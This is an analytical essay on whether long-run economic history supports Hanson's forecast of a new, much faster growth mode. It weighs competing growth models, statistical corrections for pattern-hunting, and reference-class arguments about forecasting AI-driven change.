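Roodman objected that Hanson, like most people who have fitted curves to this history, never specified the error term. If a model is a curve plus errors, and the errors can be anything, then any curve fits the data, even the outline of a city skyline. To compare two models, one has to specify how the errors arise and then calculate which model makes the data more probable.

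This matters for the 10 percent figure because Hanson measured how far history strayed from a smooth hyperbola. In Roodman's model, shocks carry forward, so a history that follows the law can stray from any smooth curve for thousands of years. A large average error is therefore evidence against the smooth curve, but only weak evidence against the same law with random shocks. Roodman avoids the problem by predicting each observation from the one before it.

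### Growth inside the eras

The two models differ most clearly on growth within each era. In the CES model, output doubled 7.6 times under farming while the growth rate stayed the same. On a single accelerating curve with B at 0.55, the same rise in output should have made growth about 18 times faster by the end of the era. The 8.9 doublings under hunting should have made it about 30 times faster. Hanson proposed a similar test on Overcoming Bias, where he said his hypothesis implies that the forager era was one big mode with fairly smooth growth.

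Historians know least about the figures that could settle this. Garfinkel fitted the law to the standard population estimates up to 1700 and estimated B at roughly −0.2 to 0.5. That range includes steady exponential growth (B = 0) and fairly strong acceleration, but narrowly excludes Roodman's 0.55. Roodman thought Garfinkel had spent too much effort rejecting B = 1, since any B above zero still leads to infinity.

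Christiano preferred a rougher check. Suppose population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700. At the same rate, it would have grown about 13,000-fold in the ten thousand years before AD 1, far more than anyone believes, so growth must have sped up during the farming era. Christiano accepted that this check depends heavily on the uncertain population figure for AD 1. If population only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, the implied earlier growth is about a hundredfold, which is quite possible, so the check no longer gives evidence of acceleration.

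### The dispute between Erdil and Christiano

Erdil and Christiano argued about the two models at length in 2022. Erdil did not understand why so many people took the hyperbolic model seriously. He said that income per head in the United States and Britain had grown at a nearly constant rate for two centuries, which a hyperbolic model could explain only as a coincidence.

Christiano replied that the steadiness was exaggerated. British income per head went from about £2,300 in 1800 to £4,900 in 1900 and £24,400 in 2000, so it grew more than twice as fast in the second century as in the first. A hyperbola would have predicted closer to a fourfold increase in the growth rate, so he agreed that its prediction was wrong, and he thought the slowdown since 1960 was its worst failure. But Hanson's model had also failed to predict the slowdown, since it has growth climbing towards 12 percent a year.

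Christiano also questioned whether an industrial mode had started in Britain and spread. If it had, Britain should have been growing at the industrial rate early on. By one set of estimates, the British economy grew 0.6 percent a year from 1476 to 1781 and 2 percent a year from then until the early twentieth century. Even at 0.6 percent, an economy doubles in a little over a century, while other farming societies took more than a thousand years to double. He asked whether the transition had already happened by 1476.

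Erdil thought the industrial transition had started in the first half of the seventeenth century and ended around 1815. He based this on a sharp break in British income per head in the mid-1600s. He then found no such break in total output, and realised that the English Civil War might have caused the one in income per head. He agreed that these figures were evidence for a smoother model, and said the picture was less clear than he had thought. He also accepted that a sum of exponentials describes the details of the transitions badly.

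Christiano's most useful suggestion was to simulate ten histories with a model in which growth speeds up smoothly apart from random shocks, then fit sums of exponentials to each. He guessed that the simulated histories would look about as much like a series of modes as the real one does. He had already tried something similar with other growth models, and reported in his comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that joining two unrelated curves gave good-looking fits even when he knew the underlying process was continuous. If his guess is right, we should expect an error as low as Hanson's whether or not the modes exist. Erdil agreed that the experiment was worth doing and said he would try it.

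Christiano also proposed refitting both models every hundred years and comparing their forecasts for the next hundred. He expected Roodman's model to assign a higher probability to what actually happened. Erdil thought Christiano might be right about this, but did not think it would settle the matter. He wanted to know how likely output was to grow more than eightfold in the time its last doubling had taken, and he trusted a model with transitions more on that question. Growth that fast has happened at most twice by Erdil's count and once by Christiano's, so there is little historical evidence about which model predicts it better.

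Erdil weakened a standard objection to separate modes, that they must be much more complicated than a single curve. He sketched a version with only five parameters, which describe how long eras last, how much faster each new one is, how noisy growth is and how sharp the transitions are. Roodman's single-curve model has four. Erdil's version needs so few because it describes the typical mode instead of fitting each one separately.

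### Predictions checked against later growth

A model's forecasts of data it was not fitted to are a better test than any of these fits. When Hanson fitted the models to data up to 1900, the sum of exponentials came close to predicting the actual growth of the twentieth century, while the CES model predicted far too little. The CES error looks smaller as a growth rate, with 3.1 percent a year predicted and 3.7 percent observed.

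Roodman did the same for his own model at many dates. Using data up to 1700, he simulated growth to 1820, and actual output in 1820 was higher than in 95 percent of the simulations. He then added the 1820 figure and forecast 1870, and so on. Output in 1870 and 1913 was again above the 90th percentile. If the model were right, output would be that high at all three dates only about once in a thousand histories. Roodman concluded that nineteenth-century growth had broken with the past. Since 1990, output has consistently been in the low percentiles of the forecasts, because growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicted. A single curve thus underestimates growth during the industrial revolution and overestimates it afterward, as one would expect if the growth rate had stepped up and then stopped rising.

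Two decades of growth after 2000 allow a direct comparison. The figures for Hanson's models below follow from his published parameters. The hyperbola uses the values that Roodman obtained when he stopped his data in 2000, with B at 0.595 and infinity in 2031, and leaves out the random shocks:

| Model, fitted to data up to 2000 | Growth in world output, 2000 to 2019 |
| --- | --- |
| Sum of exponentials | 2.4-fold |
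| CES combination | 2.7-fold |
| Hyperbola | about 5-fold |
| Actual | 2-fold |

All three were too high, and the hyperbola was by far the worst. It does even worse with De Long's data, which Hanson used. When Roodman fitted his model to that series up to 2000, half of the simulated paths reached infinity by 2022.

The comparison is a little unfair to Hanson. De Long thought official statistics miss much of the improvement in the quality and variety of goods, so he added an extra quadrupling of output between 1800 and 2000. Spread evenly, this adds about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth. The same allowance for 2000 to 2019 would raise actual growth from 2-fold to about 2.3-fold, which is close to the sum of exponentials' figure but well below the CES model's.

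Growth in the CES model approaches a limit of almost 12 percent a year, but does not pass 10 percent until about 2200. The model puts growth at 5.1 percent in 2000 and 5.9 percent in 2026, whereas actual growth from 2000 to 2019 averaged 3.7 percent. It also implies that output in 2026 should be four times its level in 2000. Output had only about doubled by 2019, so it would have had to double again in seven years, and it came nowhere near that. Hanson preferred this model, which produced his three closely matching jumps, but it has forecast badly twice, too low for the twentieth century and too high for the twenty-first.

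Some economists think even steady exponential growth is too optimistic. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, compared a model in which productivity rises by a constant percentage with one in which it rises by a constant amount. US productivity has risen each year since 1947 by about 2.5 percent of its 1947 level, so its growth rate had halved by the time productivity doubled. They estimated both models on data up to 1983, and the constant-amount model predicted the next 36 years well, while the constant-percentage model overshot. Across 23 countries, the constant-percentage model's ten-year forecast errors were typically 30 to 60 percent larger.

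Their model still needs occasional breaks. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, puts them at around 1650, 1830 and 1930, when the yearly gains became larger. Growth changes in separate steps, as in Hanson's account, but percentage growth slows after each step instead of holding steady. The steps are also far smaller than Hanson's. In the estimates by Jones and colleagues, the yearly gain in American productivity rose about three and a half times after 1930, and the percentage growth rate went from about 1.5% to 2%. These results concern productivity rather than total output, and mostly the period since 1890, so they can't rule out a much larger jump. But they make it harder to treat constant exponential growth as the natural state of an economy between jumps.

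### What depends on the choice of curve

Rejecting separate modes would not by itself remove the forecast of faster growth, because a hyperbolic curve also implies it. Roodman's curve reaches $500 trillion in 2037, nearly seven times the output of 2019. He observed that applying Hanson's reasoning repeatedly gives much the same result. He reads the curve's rise to infinity as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could surge or collapse, not as a literal prediction. When he added natural resources that growth uses up, the explosion in his simulation turned into a crash.

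The choice between separate modes and a single curve does affect how suddenly a doubling time of weeks could arrive. The doubling time would have to halve nine times to fall from 19 years to two weeks. On a smooth curve with B at 0.55, output would first have to double about sixteen times, making the economy some 80,000 times larger. A new mode that took over as sharply as farming did in the CES model could reach two weeks within about three doublings of output. Without separate modes, we could still expect acceleration, but we would have much more warning before growth became as fast as Hanson predicts.

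A third possibility, that the industrial revolution was a one-off event, is a greater threat to the forecast. Energy sources, schooling and the organisation of research may all have changed within a few centuries in a way that won't be repeated. Garfinkel considers this at least as consistent with the evidence as the hyperbola. Christiano replied that a long list of causes makes a sudden break less likely, unless something explains why they all changed together. Garfinkel thought the causes were probably linked, citing Britain, where high wages and cheap coal made it worth inventing machines to replace labour.

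If that is what happened, the size of the industrial jump reflects the difference between two particular kinds of economy, and there is no reason to expect another change to match it. There would also be no rising curve to extend, because growth would have moved from one level to another and stayed there. Another acceleration could still happen, but the case for expecting one would have to rest on what might cause it. Garfinkel himself did not go quite that far. He said that if growth has jumped twice, counting the jumps alone should put the chance of at least one more above 50 percent.

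## Allowing for the number of patterns examined

The jump sizes in Hanson's CES model nearly match, at 7.3, 7.9 and 7.2, which is the best reason to expect the next jump to be about as large. Three unrelated numbers would rarely fall so close together. But a history of growth contains many numbers that could have matched, and someone who looks through enough of them will find a match by chance. Particle physicists call this the look-elsewhere effect and have a standard way to correct for it.

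### A bump at one place and a bump anywhere

Physicists often search for a new particle by counting collisions at each possible mass. A particle would produce a bump in the counts, but a random fluctuation can produce one too. If theory predicts the particle's mass, physicists need to know only how often chance would produce such a bump at that mass. If the particle could have any mass, they need to know how often chance would produce such a bump anywhere in the range they searched, and this probability is higher. Gross and Vitells (2010), in *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics*, divide the second probability by the first and call the result the trial factor.

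They also found a quick way to estimate it. For a made-up search over masses from 0 to 120, they simulated 100 sets of data with no particle in them and counted how often the apparent signal rose past a low threshold. The average was 4.34 times, from which they calculated that the range held the equivalent of 5.6 independent places for a bump. For N such places and a bump Z standard deviations high, their approximation is

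trial factor ≈ 1 + 1.25 × N × Z

The trial factor is 22 when N is 5.6 and Z is 3. A bump with a Z of 3 has a 0.27 percent chance of appearing at one chosen mass, and so about a 6 percent chance of appearing somewhere.

Very strong evidence remains strong after the correction. When physicists at the ATLAS experiment reported the Higgs boson, the chance of a random fluctuation producing so large a bump at that one mass was about 1 in 590 million. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) gives a trial factor of about 100, which raises the chance to only about 1 in 6 million.

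Weaker patterns are often no longer significant after allowing for the number examined. Grosso and colleagues describe a 1968 survey in which the physicist Arthur Rosenfeld estimated that his field was producing at least 100,000 potential bumps a year. Chance alone should then have produced hundreds of three-standard-deviation bumps every year, enough to explain the many reported particles that nobody could find again. They also describe a computer program called GAME, which hid an experimenter's real chart among a hundred simulated from a smooth curve. The first physicist to use it judged two of the simulated charts significant and dismissed all the others, including his own.

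The correction depends on what counts as "elsewhere". As Grosso and colleagues point out, a student might count only the masses in one analysis, while the head of a laboratory might count every analysis done there. With growth, one could likewise count only the patterns Hanson considered, or every pattern anyone has looked for in long-run history. The wider count matters to most readers, since they probably heard of Hanson's pattern because it was striking, and never heard of the duller ones.

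### Analyses that nobody ran

Hanson reported two main fits, but the number of analyses someone ran can understate the number of results they would have accepted. The statisticians Gelman and Loken (2013) explain why in *The garden of forking paths*. They imagine a researcher who thinks that political context affects how well Democrats and Republicans do on a mathematics test. The effect might appear only among men, which would fit the idea that men are more ideological, or only among women, which would fit the idea that women are more sensitive to context. Even if the researcher runs a single test, several different results could have counted as a success if different data would have prompted a different test.

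Some physicists apply the same rule. *Comment on "Accumulating Evidence for the Associate Production of a Neutral Scalar"* (2021) corrects for every test that would have been performed if the data had been different. It calculates a trial factor of about 12, compared with 5 in the paper it criticises, and adds that nobody outside the original team could know how far the data influenced their choice of tests and datasets.

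Other results in the growth data would also have looked like patterns. If each jump had been two doublings larger than the one before, that would have been a regularity too, and it would have predicted even faster growth. If the eras had matched closely in length and the jumps had not matched in size, the paper could have focused on the date of the next transition. This doesn't imply that Hanson did anything improper. He published both fits, so others can see how much they differ.

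Gelman and Loken also say the problem is less serious when real differences are large, samples are large and measurement errors are small. Growth is about fifteen thousand times faster now than in the hunting era, and no choice of method would make that difference disappear. But the claim that the jumps are alike concerns small differences between two or three uncertain numbers, so it is much more vulnerable to the problem.

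### The choices in the growth data

Five choices affect which regularities appear. The first row of the table gives the choices that produce the matching jumps, and each later row changes one thing:

| Choice | Option | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hanson's preferred set | Output, CES combination, brains included | Jumps of 7.3, 7.9 and 7.2 |
| What to measure | Population instead of output | Jumps of 7.3, 7.9 and at most 4.8 |
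| Starting date | Two million BC, leaving out brains | Jumps of 7.9 and 7.2 |
| Functional form | Sum of exponentials | Jumps of 7.2, 8.1, 3.9 and 1.9 |
| Number of modes | Same sum, with the unnamed mode merged into industry | Jumps of 7.2, 8.1 and 5.8 |
| What repeats | Era length | 16, 8.9 and 7.6 doublings |
| What repeats | Transition speed | CES powers of 2.4 and 0.094 |

Hanson had good reasons for most of his choices. He preferred output to population because wealth has grown faster than population in the last century or so, so population no longer reflects what people can do. The figure of 4.8 for population comes from 1968, when population growth peaked at a rate that would double the population in 33 years.

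Forecasts have also differed in which quantity they assume will repeat. Hanson mentions that Jesse Ausubel and Perrin Meyer looked at similar steps in population in 1994 and speculated about a fourth, based on information, that would allow population to rise another tenfold. They extended the gain in the level of population, whereas Hanson extended the gain in the growth rate. The speed of the transitions doesn't repeat, since farming replaced hunting fairly sharply and industry arrived very gradually.

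Changing the functional form makes the most difference. Hanson's two models give very similar results for the jumps to hunting and to farming, but the sum of exponentials splits the industrial revolution into two small jumps, while the CES combination represents it as one large jump still under way.

The third matching number therefore depends on growth that has not happened. The jump from the farming doubling time of 909 years to the 15 years that Hanson observed in 2000 is 5.9. It reaches 7.2 only if the world economy later grows at almost 12 percent a year, and growth since 2000 has been well below the CES model's path.

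Gelman and Loken repeat a warning from Humphreys, Sanchez and Windt about studies with several reasonable measures. Researchers shouldn't draw conclusions only from the measure that shows a clear result, even if they think, perhaps correctly, that it is the least noisy. Similarly, the CES model may well be the better description of the industrial revolution, but a forecast should still allow for the chance that it isn't.

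### How often luck would produce the match

To get a sense of how surprising the match is, suppose that jumps are independent and equally likely to have any size from 0 to 12. Hanson's three jumps all lie within 0.7 of each other, and so do the last two on their own.

Wherever the first jump falls, a second will be within 0.7 of it only if it lands in a window 1.4 wide. That is 11.7 percent of the range, or slightly less after allowing for windows that stick out past the ends. In symbols, with r = 0.7/12 = 0.058, the chances are

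two jumps: 2r − r² = 11 percent

three jumps: 3r² − 2r³ = 1 percent

Suppose there were ten independent regularities to notice, each as unlikely as this one. If each has probability p, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^10, which is about 70 percent for a match between two jumps and 9 percent for a match among three.

The range from 0 to 12 and the number ten are both guesses, so the table varies them:

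| Possible jump sizes | Regularities to notice | Two jumps match | Three jumps match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 12 | 1 | 11% | 1% |
| 0 to 12 | 3 | 30% | 3% |
| 0 to 12 | 10 | 70% | 9% |
| 0 to 12 | 30 | 97% | 26% |
| 4 to 10 | 1 | 22% | 4% |
| 4 to 10 | 10 | 92% | 32% |
| 0 to 20 | 1 | 7% | 0.4% |
| 0 to 20 | 10 | 51% | 4% |

A match between two jumps is unremarkable in almost every row, but a match among three is harder to dismiss. Anyone who doubts that the growth of animal brains belongs in the series has only two jumps to compare, and should give little weight to their similarity.

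The correction is probably too harsh because it assumes the options are independent. In the growth case they all use much the same data, and some of the choices go together, since switching to the CES form also removed a mode. On the other hand, thirty may be too few if we count the patterns that other people have looked for in history.

A different chance model favours Hanson. His three jumps, from brains to industry, add up to 22.4 halvings of the doubling time. If we fix that total and cut it at two random points, the three pieces are within 0.7 halvings of each other only 0.2 percent of the time. Allowing for ten regularities that someone could have noticed raises this to 2 percent.

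Errors in the data have the opposite effect. If a hundred thousand people were alive in two million BC instead of ten thousand, the jumps would be 6.5, 8.7 and 7.2. They would then span 2.2 doublings, and under the original assumptions three random jumps would be that close about 9 percent of the time, before any correction. Since the estimate of the early population could easily be wrong by that much, the very close match is partly luck even if the true jumps were identical.

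The sum of exponentials with the unnamed mode merged gives a similar answer. Its jumps of 7.2, 8.1 and 5.8 doublings differ by at most 2.3 doublings, so the largest speed-up is about five times the smallest. Random sets of jumps would be at least that close about 10 percent of the time. The speed-ups therefore remain loosely similar under a different model, provided one accepts the merger and the brain era. If one keeps the unnamed mode, the four jumps spread over 6.2 doublings, and a third of random sets would be at least that close.

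A version of the GAME program would give a better estimate than any of these sums. Christiano's proposed simulations of smoothly accelerating growth could serve this purpose. To test the match in jump sizes, the program would also have to simulate Hanson's choices, including switching to the CES form whenever the first fit left a mode that was hard to interpret. The estimate would be the share of smooth histories that still yielded three matching jumps.

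Another remedy in physics is to look for the same bump in new data. Rosenfeld advised experimenters to treat any bump below about five standard deviations as a reason to repeat the experiment. Nobody can repeat world history, so the only new data come from the years since Hanson's fit.

### Lists of historical milestones

People have also looked for acceleration in lists of great events, and critics of those lists have shown how the choice of data can create the pattern. Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, combined thirteen lists that ran from the big bang to the present and reduced their 302 dates to 28 milestones. He sorted the dates into periods that were longer further back in time, choosing the lengths so that each period held one cluster. Only one of the twelve lists by other people covered the twentieth century, and he thought its dates too coarse, so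 he added a list of his own.

Modis assumed that the milestones were equally important. He defined importance as the complexity a milestone added, multiplied by the time until the next one. So a shorter gap after a milestone meant, by definition, that the milestone had added more complexity.

The 28 milestones gave Modis 27 such gains. He fitted two curves to them and got opposite forecasts. On an exponential curve, major turning points would come five days apart within 25 years. On a logistic curve, which rises and then levels off, the rate of change had already peaked around 1990 and the next milestone was 38 years away. He preferred the logistic curve, which fitted somewhat better.

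Later events seemed to support him, though this depends on what counts as a milestone. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change—An Update*, he noted that the exponential curve had predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none had appeared. He also suggested there that advances in AI might form part of a milestone around 2033. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he counted AI as a milestone that had already arrived, about as important as the internet, and expected the next one around 2050.

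The inventor Ray Kurzweil drew on similar lists for a well-known chart in his book *The Singularity Is Near*. It plots the time from each event to the next against how long ago the event happened, on logarithmic axes, and the points fall close to a straight line. The journalist Kevin Drum noticed that the line stopped about thirty years before the book came out. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), he extended it to the present and found that major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart. Kurzweil replied that nobody can validly extend such a chart, and that it shows only that change accelerated in the past.

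The chart's straight line may only reflect the way people make lists, an explanation given in a 2006 blog post, *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts*. Someone who wants to cover a very long period and also include recent events might naturally use a timeline marked in powers of ten and spread the events evenly along it, say at 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 years ago. The gaps between them are then 90, 900 and 9,000 years. Each gap is nine times the age of the more recent event, so plotting gaps against ages gives a straight line whatever the events were. When the blogger tested this proportionality on Modis's data, it accounted for about 70 percent of the variation. He thought population growth might explain part of the pattern in the last two thousand years, since more people make more discoveries.

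Logarithmic axes also make a good fit easier to get, because doubling or halving a number barely moves its point on the chart, as *A Cute Gimmick* (2006) observes. Jump sizes are also logarithms, so they too make large differences look small. Jumps of 7.2 and 7.9 look nearly equal, but they represent growth becoming 144 and 246 times faster.

In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber arranged forty thousand years of history into intervals, each half as long as the one before, that converged on about 2040. He also explained why readers should distrust this pattern. He was born in 1963 and wanted to live to see the end of the series, which might have led him to pick events that fit it. He also imagined a historian in 1525 who noted the printing press around 1444, the European discovery of America 48 years later and the Reformation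 another 24 years after that. This historian would have expected history to converge around 1540.

Schmidhuber suggested that individuals and societies may give equal space in memory to stretches of the past that get longer the further back they go. The last two lifetimes would then have as many remembered events as the four before them, so events would always seem to be speeding up towards the present.

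Some researchers still think the acceleration is real. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* treats Kurzweil's series and a similar one by the physicist Alexander Panov as true hyperbolic patterns. Agreement between lists is weak support for this, because modern authors all look back from about the same date. A better test would compare lists from different centuries. They should all converge on the same date if the acceleration is real, but later authors should get later dates if it appears only because people remember recent events better.

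### Measured output and chosen milestones

Hanson's data are much better than a list of milestones. He didn't decide which years were important enough to include, and the sizes of his output estimates don't depend on the gaps between dates, whereas Modis inferred the size of a milestone from the gap after it. Someone studying the same estimates in 1900 would have found roughly the same growth rates for hunting and farming. Hanson did plot time as years before 2050, a date he called somewhat arbitrary, but he also graphed growth rates against output, which doesn't require choosing a date. Selective memory cannot explain why output once took hundreds of thousands of years to double and now doubles in about twenty.

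A preference for recent events can still affect how many growth modes appear in the data. The unnamed mode in the sum of exponentials was the largest for only 173 years, and Hanson could detect it because he had good data for the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. A burst of growth that short would not show up in his two data points for the hunting era. The early jumps may therefore look large and simple partly because there are too few data points to show smaller steps within them. If so, they are a poor guide to the size of a single transition.

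## Choosing the cases to compare with the future

Even if the jumps to farming and to industry were real, large and alike, they help forecast the next change in the economy only if that change is the same kind of event. One could instead compare the next change with electricity, failed prophecies or the origin of life, and each comparison leads to a different forecast.

### The reference class problem

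A reference class is the set of past cases from which someone forecasts a new one. Suppose an insurer wants to know the chance that a fifty-year-old man who smokes, cycles and lives in Glasgow will die within ten years. Smokers, cyclists and Glaswegians die at different rates, so the estimate depends on which group the insurer uses. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach defined probability as the frequency of an outcome in a long series of cases. He saw that, under this definition, a single event has a probability only as a member of a class, and each event belongs to many classes.

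Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. Members of a narrow class are more like the case at hand, but there are fewer of them. His advice works well enough for insurers. But for the next growth transition, the narrowest class is transitions out of an industrial economy, and there have been none. A wider class of all growth transitions has two or three cases, hardly enough for reliable statistics. Widening the class again to all important inventions adds many more cases, but most of them had no visible effect on world growth.

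Reichenbach also noticed that a case can belong to two classes whose overlap nobody has studied. An insurer may know the death rates of smokers and of cyclists but not of smokers who cycle, and can't calculate that rate from the other two. If AI causes the next growth transition, that transition will also belong to the class of changes caused by a technology that a large research field set out to build. Neither farming nor industry began that way, so there is no past case in the overlap.

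Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that other definitions of probability don't avoid the difficulty. People who treat probability as a degree of belief still have to decide which statistics their beliefs should follow. Hájek proposed treating conditional probabilities as basic. The man then has one chance of dying given that he smokes and another given that he cycles, and the two don't conflict. But the insurer still has to choose one of them to set the premium.

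*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that when people make many predictions at once, as a company does when it scores all its customers, purely statistical tools can efficiently reduce the reference class problem but cannot solve it for one individual. They therefore cannot solve it for the next growth transition, which is a single case.

### Where the outside view has worked

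The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky distinguished two ways of forecasting. According to Hanson's (2005) summary on a mailing list, a forecaster taking the inside view concentrates on the case at hand, including people's intentions and the obstacles they face, while one taking the outside view looks at how similar cases turned out.

Kahneman's best-known example is a forecast that he and his colleagues got wrong. In 1976 he joined a team in Israel that was writing a high-school course on judgment and decision-making. After about a year he asked everyone to write down how long the rest would take, and the answers averaged around two years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert about similar teams. The expert said that about 40 percent had never finished and that the others had taken at least seven years. He had known this when he made his own estimate, which was as hopeful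 as everyone else's. The course took another eight years to finish.

Kahneman and Dan Lovallo wrote in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) that decision makers tend to be too optimistic because they treat their problems as unique, neglect the statistics of the past and base their predictions on plans.

Experiments support this. In one, people who described exactly where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who only gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. In another, Japanese students expected to finish an essay ten days before the deadline and finished one day before it. They had finished similar past work one day before the deadline too, and said so when asked. Planners now use past overruns to forecast the cost of large construction projects, and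 *The outside view* gives the Edinburgh tram and London's Crossrail as examples. The simplest version uses the average result for similar projects as the forecast for the new one.

In all these successes, the forecasters, or people like them, had done similar tasks many times and had a consistent bias towards optimism that past results could correct. *The outside view isn't magic* argues that past cases are useful mainly for showing that a forecaster is biased or has left something out. Nobody has measured a comparable bias in forecasts of growth transitions, so the experiments give no direct reason to expect Hanson's series to forecast them better than other methods.

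### The argument of 2005 to 2010

Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked on the dangers of advanced AI at the Singularity Institute, were already arguing about this in 2005. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, posted to the same mailing list, Yudkowsky (2005) argued that an outside view needs cases that are close to independent draws from one unchanging source. He thought it should be something one can look up, such as what happened the last dozen times somebody tried nearly the same thing. Since nothing like AI had arrived before, he thought there was no outside view of when it would arrive.

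Hanson suggested collecting past predictions of events that forecasters called unprecedented, and counting how many came true and how soon. Yudkowsky objected that a person who invents a class of cases after settling on a question will tend to choose one that gives the answer they want. He asked why one shouldn't use predictions by people whose names end in N instead. Hanson answered that forecasts based on a case's details are usually so poor that a rough comparison with other cases tends to beat them. He likened such comparisons to simple linear models, which often beat expert intuition even though the world isn't linear.

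In June 2008 Hanson applied the outside view to growth. He counted perhaps four past "singularities" (animal brains, humans, farming and industry) and told readers to expect excuses for why the next one would be an exception. Yudkowsky replied with a parable, *The Outside View's Domain*, built on Plato's argument that waking comes from sleep and sleep from waking, so by analogy the living must come from the dead, and souls must survive in the underworld.

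Yudkowsky then gave four differences, any one of which he thought would stop past growth rates from predicting the next one: AI that could redesign the whole of itself, thought at the speed of transistors, manufacturing at the scale of molecules, and minds that build other minds with chosen motives. Hanson agreed that comparisons become less useful as things differ more, but he saw no sharp point at which they become useless. He wrote that comparing two things requires only a useful abstraction that covers both. A commenter on *The Weak Inside View*, another of Yudkowsky's posts from that year, objected instead that anyone who looked closely could find many more than four growth transitions, including the evolution of multicellular life.

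In *Reference class of the unclassreferenceable* (2010), a commenter called "taw" used the outside view to argue against both of them. He put the singularity, which in these debates meant a sudden break caused by superhuman AI, in the class of "beliefs in coming of a new world, be it good or evil". He said this class was huge and had a success rate of zero, and he invited readers to find a convincing class in which the singularity would have good odds.

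Yudkowsky replied by putting taw's scepticism in the class of beliefs that the future will be just like the past, which he said also had a success rate of zero. In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010), he called this kind of exchange "reference class tennis". If he had to play, he wrote, he would compare self-improving AI with two other changes in how complex things come to be designed: the origin of life, which started evolution, and the arrival of human designers, who work differently from evolution. He would conclude that people who expect things to go on much as before end up looking far too cautious. But he preferred to avoid arguing by analogy and to use causal reasoning to make weak, vague predictions.

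### Comparing events with beliefs about events

taw's figure of zero is weaker than it looks. He gave no list of cases, so nobody can check it. Even if every case did fail, a long run of failures does not make the chance of success zero. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such cases, puts the chance that the next trial succeeds after N failures and no successes at 1/(N + 2). After 98 failed prophecies it is 1 percent.

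Farming and industry also did bring new worlds, but almost nobody predicted them. taw's class contains predictions, whereas Hanson's contains events. It is quite possible that prophets are nearly always wrong and that the economy has nevertheless changed completely two or three times. taw accepted something close to this, writing that highly unusual things do happen but are extremely difficult to predict reliably. His example was the fall of the Soviet Union, which many people later called inevitable. (A commenter replied that everyone he knew in the intelligence world in the late 1980s had expected it within ten years, but he could not point to a published record of this.)

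taw's class is therefore good evidence against trusting somebody merely because they announce a new world. It has much less bearing on an argument from measured output. Hanson is not well placed to dismiss it, though, because in 2005 he had himself proposed judging forecasts of unprecedented events by the record of such forecasts. He had chosen that class for a question about when AI would arrive, and he might not have liked what it implied about his own forecast of an economy that doubles in weeks.

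### How alike the cases have to be

Yudkowsky offered a way to tell a sound outside view from a loose analogy. With the students' essays, we have many past cases, and they are as similar to each other as they are to the new one. He compared this to drawing another ball from a barrel after drawing many similar balls from it. We may not understand what goes on inside the student, but we have good reason to think it is the same from one essay to the next.

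Growth transitions clearly fail this test's requirement for many cases, but it is less obvious whether they fail its requirement for similarity. The past transitions differ greatly from each other, both in what changed and in how suddenly, so AI could differ from all of them and still be no more different from industry than industry was from farming.

This helps Hanson less than it might seem to, because when the members of a class have little in common, almost any new case can join it, but there is less reason to expect that case to turn out as the others did. Roko, commenting on taw's post, explained that reference classes work when things that share visible features also share the hidden features that determine what happens to them. Faster growth is the visible feature here. Hanson suggests that each new mode becomes possible at a certain size or level of technology. That would be a shared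 hidden feature, but no one has observed it in all three cases.

Hanson replied to Yudkowsky that the inside and outside views are ends of a continuum. Forecasters differ in the kind of abstraction they use, and the main issue is how well grounded it is. Outside views tend to use surface features that have already proved widely useful, while inside views use more internal features and longer chains of inference. Hanson asked Yudkowsky to examine the track record of "intelligence" and "self-improving", the abstractions he relied on.

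That request is fair, but it also applies to Hanson's abstractions. Output and growth rates are about as well grounded as anything in economics, but "growth mode" is not. His two models give different counts of past modes, and nobody has yet used the idea to predict a transition before it happened. Yudkowsky suggested removing the labels and looking at the bare facts. He thought someone told only the doubling times of brains, hunters and farmers would learn little about an AI that improves itself.

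Hanson also objected to being treated as if he wanted to end the discussion. He had spent far more time on Yudkowsky's arguments than on projecting one more jump, and had never claimed that the projection was all there was to say. Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson didn't usually try to end discussion, but said that he had in the June 2008 post. The post warned that people who rejected the estimate would probably be showing off their inside knowledge, which made it harder to disagree. Yudkowsky seems right about the post's tone, although another commenter pointed out that someone can predict that an argument will be weak and still be willing to hear it.

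Part of the problem is that "outside view" now covers both a table of past overruns and a comparison between AI and agriculture, so the comparison benefits from the table's good reputation. The EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* mentions that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo proposed in 2021 to replace the term with more precise ones.

### Inventions that did not start a new mode

Neither man made much use of general-purpose technologies, an obvious alternative class of cases. Economists use the term for inventions that keep improving, spread through most of the economy and make many other inventions possible. Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar listed 24 of them in *Economic Transformations* (2005), from the domestication of plants to nanotechnology. The list includes writing, iron, the waterwheel, printing, railways, electricity, the computer and the internet.

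Four of the 24 technologies appeared near the start of one of Hanson's modes. Plant and animal domestication came near the start of farming, and the steam engine and the factory came near the start of industry. That is two new modes from 24 technologies, or one in twelve. Nearly all the others changed how people lived without changing the growth rate by anywhere near a factor of a hundred. Larks made a similar point in a comment on taw's post, writing that even flight had not raised trend growth and that the economy had kept growing at about 3 percent.

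Electricity is the hardest case to classify. In Hanson's sum of exponentials, the industrial mode overtakes the unnamed one in 1903, just as electricity and the petrol engine were spreading, so one could credit them with raising the growth rate by 1.9 doublings, or about fourfold. American manufacturing productivity also rose faster in the 1920s, as factories switched to electric motors. Even on this generous reading, the increase is far smaller than the one in Hanson's forecast, which requires growth to become at least 144 times faster.

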